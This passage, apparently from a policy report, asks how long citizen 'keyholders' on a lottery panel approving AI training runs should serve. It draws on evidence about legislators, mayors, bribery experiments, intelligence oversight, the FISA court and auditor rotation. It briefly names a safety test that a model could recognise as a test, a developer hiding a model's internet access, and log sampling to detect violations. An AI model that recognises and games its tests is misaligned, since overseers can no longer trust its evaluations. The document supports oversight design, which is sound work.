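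They prefer a second explanation, in which legislators treat effort as an investment. A deputy might close his law practice, rent a flat near Congress or spend weeks studying a border treaty, and each of these is worthwhile only if he stays long enough. Bills took an average of 327 days from introduction to approval, and only a quarter of the deputies won re-election, so a two-year member could easily leave office before his work produced anything.

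Two further results support this explanation. On most measures, term length had less effect on deputies near the top of their party's list, who could expect to return whatever term they drew. In their first two years, when neither group was close to a campaign, senators with six-year terms introduced 81% more bills than those with four-year terms.

The American evidence is less clear on the cause. Two-year senators in Illinois raised more than twice as much money as their colleagues in the last six months before the election, but by then the Texas and Arkansas legislatures had long finished their regular sessions. Fundraising therefore cannot easily explain the missed votes and smaller number of bills in those states, though visits to the district and media appearances might. Titiunik suggests that the effect did not appear in Illinois because its senators work full time and have larger staffs.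 If she is right, giving members more time and support may have some of the same benefits as a longer term.

Citizens chosen by lot would not campaign, so if campaigning were the whole explanation, there would be no case for giving them longer terms. The investment explanation applies to them, but less strongly, because a keyholder has no bills to pass and no seat to win back. Their effort pays off mainly by making later requests easier to judge. Suppose that 40 hours spent learning how safety tests work saves a member five hours on each later request. At four requests a year, the member needs two years to recover the time, so a member with a one-year term who thought only about their own workload would not spend the 40 hours.

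Requiring training before the term starts, as Frazier's plan does, would take this choice away from members. Longer terms would then be more useful for study that is hard to require, such as reading about a new testing method.

In the Argentine senate, longer terms raised the effort of experienced senators about as much as that of newcomers, which is relevant to how long this benefit lasts. If senators were putting that effort mainly into learning how Congress works in general, longer terms should have affected the experienced members less, because they already had that knowledge. Dal Bó and Rossi conclude that such knowledge goes out of date or that new subjects keep giving senators reasons to study. Both seem likely for AI.

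### Italian mayors and their builders

Besides effort, the trade-off includes the harm that time in office may do. The best evidence of that harm comes from *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement* (Coviello and Gagliarducci, 2017), which examined 28,058 auctions for public works that Italian towns held between 2000 and 2005. In these auctions, building firms offer a discount on a maximum price set by an engineer.

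Towns that keep re-electing a mayor may differ from those that don't, so Coviello and Gagliarducci focused on close elections. A mayor who wins another term by a few votes is probably much like one who loses by a few, so comparing their towns shows the effect of another term. This sample contained 12,687 auctions and 2,268 mayors.

When a mayor served an additional term, the number of bidders fell by about 11% and the winning discount by 5.7%. The average project, worth €540,000, cost about €3,400 more. Local firms won slightly more often, and the share of a mayor's contracts going to the top firm rose by about a quarter. Coviello and Gagliarducci have no direct evidence that anyone broke the law. Experienced mayors' projects also finished later, which makes it less likely that the mayors were paying more for better builders.

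The extra cost is only about 0.6% of the price, and the fall in the discount is hard to see in the plots at the point where mayors just win. The drop in bidders and the rise in repeat winners are easier to see, and they also fit best with a mayor and a few builders growing comfortable with each other.

The problem seems to grow steadily with time in office rather than start suddenly after some number of years. In a simpler comparison across all the mayors, an additional 3.8 years in office went with about 7% fewer bidders, or roughly 2% a year, and Coviello and Gagliarducci found no sign that the effect sped up or slowed down. If keyholders' exposure grew in the same way, no term would be short enough to be safe, and each additional year would add about as much risk as the last. The best time to replace members would then depend mostly on when they stop getting better at the job.

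A keyholder would deal with far fewer companies than an Italian mayor does, and might get to know them sooner. But a keyholder has fewer ways to do favours than a mayor, who appoints the official running the auctions. Newly elected mayors were more likely to replace that official, which may be how they gained control over the auctions. A citizen panel should therefore probably not choose the staff who prepare its files, even though it has to rely on them.

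The harm from an additional mayoral term looks larger in the close elections than in the simple comparison. Coviello and Gagliarducci think this is because voters tend to re-elect mayors who run auctions well, which hides some of the harm in the simple comparison. Nobody would choose which keyholders stay on a lottery panel, so the larger estimates from close elections are probably the better guide.

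### A term with no second chance

Brazilian mayors can serve at most two consecutive terms. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used federal audits of how towns spent government money to compare first-term mayors, who could run again, with second-term mayors, who could not. The sample had 476 observations, according to IDP's *Brazilian electoral system*. First-term mayors misused a 27% smaller share of the money, a difference of about $55,000 for a town with average federal funding.

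Ferraz and Finan explain this with a simple model. A dishonest mayor in his first term can steal an amount r now and lose the next election, or behave well and keep his job. He steals only if

r > δ(μ + E),

where μ is what he expects to steal in a second term, E is the value he puts on holding office, and δ is a number below one that reduces the value of future gains. If μ and E add up to $100,000 and δ is 0.9, he turns down anything up to $90,000. In his last term there is no future job to protect, so the right-hand side falls to zero and any sum is worth taking.

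A citizen with a single, non-renewable term is in that position from the first day. Most people have reasons other than re-election not to take bribes, so this doesn't make the citizen dishonest. But the term offers no reward for good behaviour, so the law has to supply one.

The threat of losing pay deters bribery a little. A keyholder who earns $80,000 a year and has 18 months left would lose $120,000 if removed for taking a bribe. If the chance of discovery is one in four, the expected loss is $30,000, which would hardly discourage someone whose vote could decide a $336 million training run. By the last month, the expected loss is almost nothing. A longer term gives keyholders more to lose at the start but not at the end, so the main penalties have to be ones that still apply after a keyholder leaves, such as prison or a large fine.

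The Brazilian results offer some hope that penalties and publicity can replace re-election. First- and second-term mayors differed little in towns that had local media or a public prosecutor. In towns without local media, the difference was nine percentage points. Ferraz and Finan also checked whether second-term mayors stole more only because they had had more time to learn how. The difference remained among mayors with equal political experience, though they could not rule out learning altogether.

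Losing the chance of re-election seems to reduce effort as well as honesty. According to *How do electoral incentives affect legislator behavior* (2021), American state legislators who cannot run again sponsor fewer bills, do less committee work and miss more votes. The legislators encouraged by Argentina's longer terms could hope to return to office, but keyholders could not, which is another reason to expect a smaller gain from lengthening keyholders' terms.

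Italian mayors who had reached their term limit ran slightly better auctions than other mayors of similar experience, though the pattern reversed in small towns. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the Brazilian findings, because many of the Italian mayors still had a political future to protect, which citizen keyholders would not have. About 46% later won another post in the same town government, often as councillors.

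The Italian study also only partly separates the effect of longer service from the effect of losing the chance of re-election. Of the 1,737 mayors in the close-election sample who were past their first term, only 24 could run again, so the two almost always coincided, as they did in Brazil. Coviello and Gagliarducci therefore also compared mayors first elected before a 1993 reform with those first elected after it, because the earlier group could serve one more term. The results were similar, which makes it less likely that the term limit alone explains them.

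Changing the length of a keyholder's single term would affect the Italian problem of familiarity but not the Brazilian one, because a single term of any length offers no chance of re-election. The case for a short term therefore depends on preventing familiarity, and anything else that prevents it weakens that case.

### Why bribery needs repeated dealings

A company that bribes an official cannot sue if the official takes the money and then decides against the company. The official therefore needs some other reason to keep the bargain, usually the prospect of more bribes.

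Suppose a company pays a member $30,000 in advance for each favourable vote, and the member considers the risk and guilt of each one equivalent to losing $20,000. Taking the money without delivering the vote saves the member that $20,000 but gives up a $10,000 profit on every later deal. The member therefore has reason to deliver only if they expect more than two further deals. If each company makes one large request a year, a member with a one-year term gets only one request from it and has no reason to deliver. A member at the start of a four-year term can expect three more after the first.

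After the German federal government adopted staff rotation as a precaution against corruption, Abbink tested the policy in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*. Some participants played potential bribers and others played officials. One version kept the same pairs throughout, and the other paired participants at random in every round. Random pairing significantly reduced both the size of the bribes and the number of harmful decisions that resulted from them.

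In a similar experiment, reported in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020), officials who had taken a bribe were less likely to return the favour to a stranger than to a regular partner. The German participants who played firms offered strangers fewer and smaller bribes, which suggests they expected this.

Rotation may also reduce bribery in ways that don't depend on weakening firms' trust in officials. In *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020) studied officials who had committed to reciprocating bribes, so firms did not need to worry about being cheated. Rotation did not reduce the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. Perhaps the officials were less willing to take money from someone they did not know.

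Abbink's officials kept their jobs for the whole experiment and only their partners changed, so his result is better evidence for choosing members at random for each request than for replacing them every year. In the earlier example of drawing 12 members from a pool of 60, a member with a four-year term would judge a company that applies once a year an average of 0.8 times. On a fixed panel of 12, a member with a one-year term would judge it once. Members of the larger pool therefore have four times as long to learn, but judge each company slightly fewer times over their terms.

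Rotation deters bribery less well if the company and a new member have another way to trust each other. A consultant who stays on as members rotate, and who has arranged payments to earlier ones, can vouch for the company to the next. The company can also pay half in advance and half after the vote, if it can find out how the member voted. A single $336 million decision may justify the effort of arranging a bribe even if the two sides never meet again. Participants in the laboratory experiments play for small sums and have no consultants, so the results probably overstate what rotation alone would achieve.

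Supervision is another way to reduce bribery without shortening terms. Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws*, ran a bribery experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries and added a monitor who could report and punish offenders. Bribery fell substantially because people expected the monitor to expose it. A compute panel could try for the same effect by having undercover investigators offer members fake bribes and see who reports them.

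### Where influence went in American statehouses

When a body replaces its members often, people who are not members usually stay on. In the 1990s, American states began to limit how long legislators could serve. California, for example, allowed six years in the lower house and eight in the senate. That is long compared with service on a citizen panel, but legislators have a much broader job to learn.

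Governors gained the most power from legislative term limits. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Report chronicles downside of term limits* (2006) describes a study of several states in which legislators made far fewer changes to governors' budgets after the limits took effect. Committee chairs had less time to learn their subjects and relied more on lobbyists and staff. Carey, Niemi and Powell also found that power shifted from majority party leaders to governors, and possibly to legislative staff.

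The effect on lobbyists is more disputed. The Cato Institute, a think tank that supports term limits, argues that lobbyists lost the long friendships they had depended on and that new legislators asked officials tougher questions. The broadest study, edited by Kurtz, Cain and Niemi, did not find the helpless legislatures that the harshest critics had predicted, according to one reviewer. Cain and Kousser found mixed results in California, where the limits had done little to discourage career politicians.

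Much of this evidence consists of case studies and legislators' own opinions, and the states that adopted term limits may already have differed from the others. The budget result is more concrete and the closest to a compute request, because a governor's budget is a long technical document that the executive prepares and legislators must approve. Inexperienced keyholders might likewise accept whatever government officials recommended, so short terms could protect a panel from companies while making it more dependent on the state. The panel could check for this by recording how often members challenge officials' recommendations and whether they do so more as they gain experience.

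Term limits may also have made some lobbyists less honest. Pew Charitable Trusts reports that lobbyists knew their dealings with a legislator would end on a certain date, and that in some cases this led to unethical behaviour. Repeated dealings give an honest legislator time to learn who tells the truth, although they also help a briber and an official trust each other. A company that misleads a keyholder in her last month will never have to deal with her again. If keyholders serve short terms, the panel's files on past requests should therefore also show what each company claimed and whether it proved true.

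## Term limits on US intelligence overseers

In 1976 the US Senate set an eight-year limit on serving on the committee that oversees the CIA and the other intelligence agencies. Unlike the term limits in state legislatures, it didn't restrict how long members could serve in the whole chamber. The senators on the committee resemble compute keyholders in some ways. Few have a background in the subject, much of what they read is secret and technical, and most of it comes from the agencies they oversee. The Senate dropped the limit in 2004 to build up expertise. The House of Representatives has kept the limit on its own intelligence committee.

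### Why the Senate limited service

Before the 1970s, small congressional subcommittees supervised the CIA and asked few questions. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018) quotes Leverett Saltonstall, a senator who sat on two of them. He said that CIA officials were willing to talk, but there were things he would rather not know. In 1974, the press reported that the CIA had spied on Americans who opposed the Vietnam War, and both chambers opened inquiries. Many in Congress concluded that the old subcommittees had been too close to the agencies.

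The Senate created its permanent intelligence committee on 19 May 1976 by 72 votes to 22 (Kaiser 1978, *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*). The founding resolution, reprinted in the *United States Senate Manual, 107th Congress*, barred senators from serving more than eight years in a row and called for a third of the members to be new in each two-year Congress, where practicable. The second rule was stricter, because replacing a third of the committee every two years gives an average service of six years.

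The limit was supposed to stop members from becoming too close to the agencies, but the agencies can win over newcomers too. A CIA assessment of the resolution suggested that a committee with no ties to past oversight could become "a powerful defender" once it had learned about the agencies' programmes. The agencies would do much of the teaching. A company that helped to train new keyholders could gain their sympathy in the same way.

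Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946, came to know its subject very well and became one of the most powerful committees in Washington. Congress abolished it in 1977, partly because it was both shaping nuclear policy and overseeing the agency that carried out that policy. The conflict came from these two roles as well as from the members' familiarity with the industry. A compute panel could avoid this conflict by having no part in planning a national AI programme whose training runs it would later have to approve.

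### The repeal in 2004

The 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight "dysfunctional" and made strengthening it one of its five main recommendations. According to the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), the commission wanted to abolish term limits so that committee members could accumulate experience.

In *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight* (2011), the political scientist Zegart lists three reports from 1996 that had already proposed this, one of them by the House committee's own staff. Roll Call's *9/11 Panel Eyes Hill Oversight* (2004) reports that Rob Simmons, a former CIA officer who became the Senate committee's staff director and later a congressman, had opposed the limits since the mid-1980s. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, told Zegart that the limits were "stupid".

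Support for longer service from people who used to work for the agencies is hard to interpret. They may have seen how little an inexperienced overseer achieves, or they may have preferred to deal with people they knew. The same doubt would apply if AI companies asked for longer-serving keyholders.

In May 2004, before the commission reported, members of the Senate committee put a repeal of their own term limit into their annual intelligence bill, but the Armed Services Committee recommended deleting it. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (2004) reports that Trent Lott introduced a separate resolution on 1 October and that the Senate passed an expanded version eight days later by 79 votes to 6. Four of the committee's 17 voting members had reached eight years and would otherwise have had to leave at the next Congress.

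The original one-sentence text of the U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 445* (2004) deleted the paragraph containing the eight-year limit and the request for new members. A chamber that sets its own term limits can remove them this easily, even when some members are about to reach them. A compute panel's limits should therefore be in a statute that the panel cannot change, and any extension should apply only to future members.

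Roll Call's *Hill Balks on 9/11 Panel Oversight Ideas* (2005) reports that a senior Senate aide called ending the limit the only meaningful thing the chamber's leaders had done to reform oversight. The House did not follow. According to The Forward's *For Our Consideration*, Nancy Pelosi's office said in late 2006, shortly before she became Speaker, that the commission had left the matter for Congress to consider, and noted that the House committee sets seniority afresh in each Congress.

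The *Rules of the House of Representatives* still bar a member from serving on the intelligence committee in more than four of any six successive Congresses, so someone who has served eight years in a row must normally stay off it for four. This version of the limit dates from 1995, and since 2003 it has not applied to the chair or the most senior member of the minority party. The exemption keeps some experience on the committee, but it does so by retaining the two members who already have the most influence and whom an agency would most like to befriend.

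### Why many members left early

Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that members usually spent half of their eight years on the committee learning the basics. If so, about half the committee would still be learning at any time, even if every member served the full eight years. Few members start with relevant experience. Zegart found that only two of the 535 members of Congress in 2009 had ever worked for an intelligence agency.

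She also compared the share of members who served for at least ten years on different committees between 1975 and 2008.

| Committee | Senate | House |
|---|---|---|
| Armed Services | 30% | 32% |
| Banking | 31% | 23% |
| Intelligence | 15% | 5% |

These figures partly reflect the rule itself, since an eight-year limit makes ten years of service unusual. Zegart's finding that most members of the House committee served for four years or less is more informative, because the rules would have let them stay much longer. In the Congress that began in 1993, 11 of the committee's 19 members were new.

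Zegart argues that intelligence oversight does little for a politician's career. Members of the Agriculture Committee can win subsidies for farmers at home, and farmers' groups will supply them with information and thank them for the subsidies. Members of the intelligence committees can hardly talk about what they do. Hayden told Zegart that serving there never brings a member's district a new bridge or road. A term limit gives ambitious legislators a convenient reason to move to a committee more useful to their career.

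She therefore doubts that Congress had the limits mainly to keep members from growing too close to the agencies, and points out that the armed services committees never had them. This is a fair objection, but many in Congress thought the armed services committees' CIA subcommittees had been too close to the agencies before the scandal of the 1970s. The Senate may have adopted its limit because of the scandal and kept it for nearly thirty years because members found it convenient.

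If so, removing the limit would not be enough to make members stay. In 1987, 73% of the Senate committee's members also held one of the chamber's top posts, by Zegart's count. That share fell to 47% in 1997 and 33% in 2007, three years after the repeal. The 2004 resolution also moved the committee into the Senate's top category, where a senator may normally hold only two seats. Staying on the intelligence committee could therefore keep a senator off one that mattered more to voters.

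The lack of reward also seems to have made members work less hard. They have to read classified documents in a secure room, and one staff member estimated that fewer than half the members came in to do it.

Citizen keyholders would not face re-election or have a better committee to move to, so a longer term would probably lead to longer service. But they too would do secret work that brings them little credit, and a four-year term would not ensure that they read the files. A compute panel could pay members for reading time, record who has opened each file, and require members to read the relevant files before they vote. If many members resign early, the panel should find out why before it lengthens the term.

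### Did oversight improve?

Oversight is hard to judge when most of it is secret. Zegart counted 23 hearings by the House intelligence committee in 2005, including closed ones, compared with 104 by the House's foreign affairs committee. She warns that such counts miss phone calls and other informal work. They also miss cases in which an agency drops a bad plan because it expects a hearing. Her figures do not compare the Senate committee before and after the repeal of its term limits.

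She interviewed more than 80 officials, legislators and staff, many of them after 2004, and nearly all thought oversight was bad and getting worse. In 2007 Lee Hamilton, former vice chair of the 9/11 Commission, told the Senate committee that Congress was not doing its job. The House Intelligence Committee wrote in 2026 that the need for stronger oversight had only grown. These opinions do not show that the repeal failed, because the intelligence budget had doubled and the parties had become more hostile to each other in the meantime. A better test would compare how the two committees handled the same programmes after 2004, when only one had a term limit.

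Part of the problem was that the committees could not enforce their views. Congress authorises spending in one set of committees and provides the money in another. Tim Roemer, a former member of the House committee, said that intelligence officials who disliked its decisions went instead to "two or three people on the Appropriations Committee". The Senate committee twice voted to cancel a secret satellite programme, and the appropriators overruled it both times. More experience would not have fixed this. A compute panel would have the same weakness if a company could take a rejected request to a minister or another regulator.

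Dianne Feinstein and Ron Wyden joined the committee in January 2001 and would have had to leave in early 2009 under the old rule. The repeal allowed them to stay, and Feinstein became chair that year. She oversaw an inquiry into how the CIA had held and interrogated terrorism suspects. Its summary, published in December 2014, found that the agency had repeatedly given inaccurate information to the White House, the Justice Department and the committee. The inquiry lasted more than five years, so continuity mattered. But the committee's staff exposed the inaccuracies by going through more than six million pages of CIA records. Senior members with years of experience had attended some of the original briefings without discovering them.

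Wyden's case shows that secrecy rules can stop a member from publicly correcting a false statement. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was wrong, but he wasn't allowed to say so. The public found out three months later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the agency's phone-records programme.

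Under House rules, there is a slow way around this problem. Any member of the House intelligence committee can request a vote on publishing secret information, which the committee must hold within five days. If it votes to publish something the government wants kept secret, the President has five days to object, and the full House can then decide. A keyholder who detects a false claim can at least refuse to sign, but on a panel that needs 8 of 12 signatures, one refusal does not stop the run. The keyholder should also be able to show the evidence to the other members and have the vote postponed while someone checks it.

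### The surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is closer to a compute panel than either committee is, because it must approve certain kinds of surveillance before the government can carry them out. It usually hears only the government's side, in secret. The Chief Justice chooses its 11 members from sitting federal judges. They serve for up to seven years and can never be appointed again. Their terms are staggered, and on average one or two seats open each year.

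In May 2006 the court allowed the NSA to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, but not what they said. Analysts could search them only for numbers they had good reason to link to terrorism. The court renewed its permission about every three months.

In January 2009 the government told the court that the NSA had been breaking this condition from the start. Each day, the agency automatically compared new records with an "alert list" of nearly 18,000 phone numbers, fewer than 2,000 of which had met the court's standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote in March that the government had repeatedly described the process inaccurately. For about six months afterwards, the NSA needed the court's approval for most searches.

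In October 2011 Judge John Bates ruled on a different programme, which collected internet communications. The government had disclosed that the NSA sometimes picked up several messages bundled together, including some unrelated to its target. As a result, the agency was collecting tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year. Bates noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major programme.

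Longer terms would probably not have helped the judges uncover either problem. Walton had been on the court for almost two years when he wrote his opinion, and Bates for more than five. In both cases, the court learned of the problem because the government disclosed it. Several judges had approved the phone programme before that disclosure, and nothing in the applications showed that the alert list worked differently from the description.

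The officials who wrote those descriptions were not necessarily lying. When the NSA reviewed the phone programme in 2009, it found that no single person there had fully understood how the system worked, so even an expert judge questioning an honest official might have received the wrong answer. An AI company could also mislead a panel by accident, for example if the executive who signs a request does not know that another team has given the model internet access.

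People and checks closer to the systems revealed the errors. In 2009, Justice Department lawyers, who had a duty to be truthful to the court, noticed the discrepancy during a briefing at the NSA and reported it. In 2011, after the court pressed for more detail, the NSA manually reviewed a random sample of about 50,000 intercepted items. The review gave the court an estimate of the size of the problem, which it had previously known only from a general description.

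A compute panel could use the same method on a company's logs. If one log entry in 1,000 records a model doing something the request ruled out, a random sample of 3,000 entries has about a 95% chance of including at least one. That chance is the same however long the keyholders have served, but the method only works if the company hands over complete logs and the person checking them can recognise a violation.

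Experience still has some use. Bates could treat the third misrepresentation as part of a pattern because he knew about the earlier two. A keyholder with a one-year term might see only one incident and accept the company's apology. The panel's files on past requests would also help, provided the staff who keep them include awkward cases.

The court's record also covers only the errors the government found and reported, so nobody can use it to calculate how often judges are misled. Since 2015, the court has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases. They can challenge a weak legal argument, but an outside lawyer who read the phone-records applications in 2006 would have seen the same false description as the judges. Whoever argues against a request to a compute panel should therefore be able to inspect the cluster and the model as well as read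 the file.

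## Whether newcomers are easier to mislead: auditors and phishing tests

The two surveillance court judges, Walton and Bates, are too few to show whether an experienced overseer is harder to mislead than a new one. Company audits provide far more examples. An auditor is an outsider who has limited time to check a company's financial statements and depends on managers who know the business better and may be hiding something. The law also limits how long some auditors may stay, which lets researchers study what happens when a new one takes over.

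Audit research may overstate the danger of familiarity on a citizen panel and understate the danger of inexperience. A company pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please it that a keyholder on a public salary would not have. A new auditor has also usually checked other companies' accounts for years, while a new keyholder would be unfamiliar with both the company and the work.

### How long an auditor may stay

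The US Congress tightened the rules for auditors in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the partner who leads a public company's audit must leave it after five years in a row and stay away for the next five. The same limit applies to the concurring partner, who reviews the lead partner's work. Other partners with a large role in the audit may stay for seven years, then must take a two-year break. The accounting firm itself can stay as long as the company wants.

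Audit partners cannot reset the limit on their years with a client by changing firms. PwC (2003) reproduces an official answer about a partner who had audited a company for three years, then joined another accounting firm and kept the same client. The partner could lead the audit for only two more years, because the rule is partly meant to provide a "fresh look". A compute panel would need a similar rule for its technical advisers. Otherwise, an adviser who had worked with one AI company for years could move to another consultancy and keep working with that company.

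The European Union limits a whole audit firm to ten years with a client, under Article 17 of its 2014 audit regulation, which is reproduced in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*. The CEAOB, a committee of European audit regulators, quotes the regulation's aim of countering the "familiarity threat". Countries may allow a longer stay if the company invites competing bids or appoints a second auditor to work alongside the first. According to Accountancy Europe's *Audit Rotation 2022*, 18 European countries allowed an extension after a competition, most often for ten more years. The existing auditor can win and stay for 20 years in total. The competition may lower the price, but it does not reduce the auditor's familiarity with the client.

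A compute panel that replaced its members but kept its staff would be closer to the American system, in which a new lead partner takes over a team that already knows the client but may have picked up bad habits.

### Fraud in the first three years

Carcello and Nagy (2004) compared companies cited for fraudulent financial reporting between 1990 and 2001 with companies that had no known fraud. Fraud was more likely in the first three years after a company hired its auditor. They found no evidence that fraud was more likely under long-serving auditors, and concluded that forcing companies to change auditors could make audits worse.

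Most accountants and their clients held a similar view. Congress had considered making companies change accounting firms and asked its watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to study the idea. *Public Accounting Firms* (2003) surveyed 97 of the larger accounting firms, of which 74 replied, and a sample of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies. About 79% of respondents in both groups thought an audit was more likely to fail in its early years. Of those who expressed a view, more than 83% thought a new firm needed at least two to three years to know a client well enough to work without extra resources.

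These opinions come from people with a stake in the outcome. Fortune 1000 companies had used the same auditor for an average of 22 years, and about a tenth had kept theirs for more than 50, so accounting firms would have lost some of their oldest clients if changes had been compulsory. Their estimate of the learning period is still a useful warning. If trained accountants need two years to understand a new client, a citizen with a one-year term may never fully understand an AI developer, although a keyholder has to judge only one request at a time.

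The fraud result has a different weakness, because companies choose when to change auditors. Suppose ten dishonest companies replace their auditor every two years to avoid awkward questions, while 90 honest ones do so every 20 years. In a typical year, 19 of the 100 companies have an auditor in its first two years. Ten of those 19 are dishonest, while none of the other 81 are. New auditors would appear much worse than experienced ones at preventing fraud, even if they were equally good at it.

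*Selection bias in audit firm tenure research* found that companies that go on to keep their auditors for a long time already differ from other companies at the start of the relationship, in ways that also affect measures of audit quality. Comparing new auditors with long-serving ones therefore mixes up the effect of experience with differences between their clients. Following the same company and auditor over time is more reliable.

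Another complication is that researchers can count only the frauds that somebody discovers. If new auditors are better at exposing fraud, more of the known cases will come from their early years. A study of corrected accounts, described by CPA Practice Advisor (2018), suggests that this is possible. The researchers counted how many false annual reports an auditor had approved before the company issued a correction. Auditors with shorter service discovered the problem sooner, and among those who had served three years or less, the misreporting lasted a little under a year on average.

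The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 forced many companies to change auditors. GAO looked for signs that the new auditors were finding old mistakes by counting the Fortune 1000 companies that corrected their annual accounts because of errors or fraud.

| Year | Corrected accounts after changing auditor | Corrected accounts without changing auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 10.7% of 28 companies | 2.5% of 932 companies |
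| 2002 | 3.9% of 204 companies | 1.2% of 756 companies |

The difference in 2001 depends on only three companies, but the 2002 figures show a difference in the same direction, with about eight corrections among the companies that changed auditor. GAO warned against crediting the new auditors, because in most cases it could not tell whether an auditor, a manager or a regulator had found the mistake, or whether they did so before or after the change. Andersen's former clients may also have already had worse accounts, or faced closer attention after the scandal.

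### When rotation is compulsory

Compulsory rotation of partners provides a better test, because neither the company nor the partner chooses when the partner leaves. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang studied it in China using records of audit adjustments. These are corrections an auditor requires a company to make to its draft accounts before publishing them, so they show the auditor changing something that managers wanted to report.

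Adjustments became more common in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first year. Lennox and colleagues concluded that audits were better in the years around a change. But the increase after the change could also come from new partners objecting to reasonable figures because they don't know the company. People GAO interviewed worried that a new auditor might challenge earlier judgements too aggressively when the previous auditor was no longer there to explain them.

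Inexperience cannot explain the increase before the change, because that is when the departing partner knows the client best. A more likely reason is that the partner expects a successor to read the files and does not want to leave an embarrassing mistake in them. Besides bringing in someone new, rotation may therefore improve the work of people about to leave. A compute panel could try for the same effect by having each new member review a sample of their predecessor's decisions and report any serious concerns to an outside inspector.

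In GAO's survey, by contrast, about 59% of American accounting firms said that if the law made whole firms rotate, they would probably move their best staff to other clients as the end approached. Most of those firms thought this would make a failed audit more likely. The Chinese result does not contradict them, because when only the partner leaves, the firm keeps the client and has a reason to maintain the quality of its audits. Departing keyholders have no client to keep. Some might become more careful because a successor will check their work, while others might lose interest.

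Evidence from compulsory partner changes in the United States was less encouraging for rotation. Most companies did not have to name their audit partner at the time, so researchers searched 1.3 million corporate filings for mentions of a change under the five-year rule. They found 171 changes in the filings and some official correspondence, and compared the quality of the companies' accounts before and after. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) reported that the research weakened the case for extending compulsory rotation to whole firms. The sample is small, and companies that chose to mention the change may not be typical.

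The Chinese rules also let partners return to a client after a two-year break, so a company unhappy with a strict new auditor may be able to wait for the old one to come back. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* found that a partner was more likely to return when the company had faced larger adjustments just before the break ended, and that returning partners tended to treat their former clients more favourably. Advisers to a lottery panel could arrange a similar return, though its members could not, so a break for advisers should probably be much longer than two years.

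The University of Kentucky's *Have you kept your auditor too long* describes research in which audits of private companies got worse when the auditor had been there for many years, while audits of public companies remained good. The research used an accounting firm's internal assessments of its own work. The article attributes the difference to outside pressures. In GAO's survey, about 62% of the accounting firms said that the threat of lawsuits or action by regulators put at least moderate pressure on them to deal properly with serious problems. A keyholder whose decisions stayed secret, and who could face no consequences for careless work, would be closer to the auditor of a private company.

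### Knowing less and questioning more

The audit results conflict less if newcomers and experienced people miss different things. A new auditor may not know that a company usually records its sales in March, and so miss a suspicious sale in December. But the same auditor may ask why the company values an old factory so highly, a question the previous auditor stopped asking years ago.

A compute request can contain both kinds of problem. Suppose half the flaws in a company's requests are technical, such as a safety test that the model could recognise as a test, and half are old assumptions that nobody questions any more, such as the belief that a certain network has no outside connection. If a new member spots 10% of the technical flaws and 60% of the old assumptions, and an experienced member does the reverse, each finds 35% of all flaws. Working separately, two new members would find about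 52% between them, as would two experienced members, while a new member and an experienced one would find 64%.

The figures are invented, but they show why a mixed panel could do better than either a new or an experienced one. Staggered terms would therefore help by mixing new and experienced members, as well as by limiting the number of novices. The benefit of mixing disappears if new members copy their colleagues. They might be reluctant to ask a basic question in front of people who have been there for two years, or assume somebody has already asked it. The panel could have every member write down their questions about a file before discussing it, and send all the questions to the company.

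A member who objects to every unfamiliar detail will delay safe runs and may teach colleagues to ignore that member's objections. The number of objections would therefore be a poor measure of a new member's performance. Planted test requests would show how many of the objections were justified.

Companies can't choose the members of a lottery panel, which removes one cause of the bias in the fraud studies, but they can choose when to apply. A company with a weak technical case would do best to apply just after several new members join, and one relying on an old assumption just before they join. The panel could reduce this advantage by announcing fixed decision dates and randomly assigning each request to one of the next two or three dates.

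### What phishing tests could add

An outsider who can trick a keyholder into signing may not need to convince them that a run is safe. Phishing messages imitate a trusted sender to get someone to reveal a password, open a harmful file or approve something they don't understand. Many employers test their staff by sending harmless versions of these messages and counting how many people respond. In principle, these tests could show whether people become harder to deceive the longer they spend in a job.

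There is little good evidence on whether new staff are more likely than experienced staff to respond to phishing. Peer-reviewed field studies that compare the two groups are hard to find, and companies that sell security training have an interest in the figures they publish. It would be unwise to assume that new keyholders are more vulnerable, though that sounds plausible.

New members could be easier or harder to mislead than experienced ones. A new member doesn't yet know who normally writes to keyholders or what a genuine request looks like, and expects messages from strangers about accounts and passwords. An experienced member can recognise an odd request, but may approve familiar-looking messages without reading them. An outsider has also had more time to learn the experienced member's habits and write a convincing imitation.

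Comparing staff by time in the job would have some of the same problems as the fraud studies. New staff may be younger, do different work or have fewer messages to deal with. Staff who repeatedly fail tests may leave or receive extra training, so those who remain would look better even if they had learned nothing from experience. A more useful study would follow randomly chosen staff and send them the same imitation messages after one month, six months and two years in the job. It should also record who reports the messages, since one quick report can protect everyone else.

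A 12-member panel is too small to learn from tests of its own members whether newcomers are easier to mislead. If new members failed 20% of tests and experienced ones 10%, a study would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large government department could run the study instead, preferably with staff who handle confidential requests.

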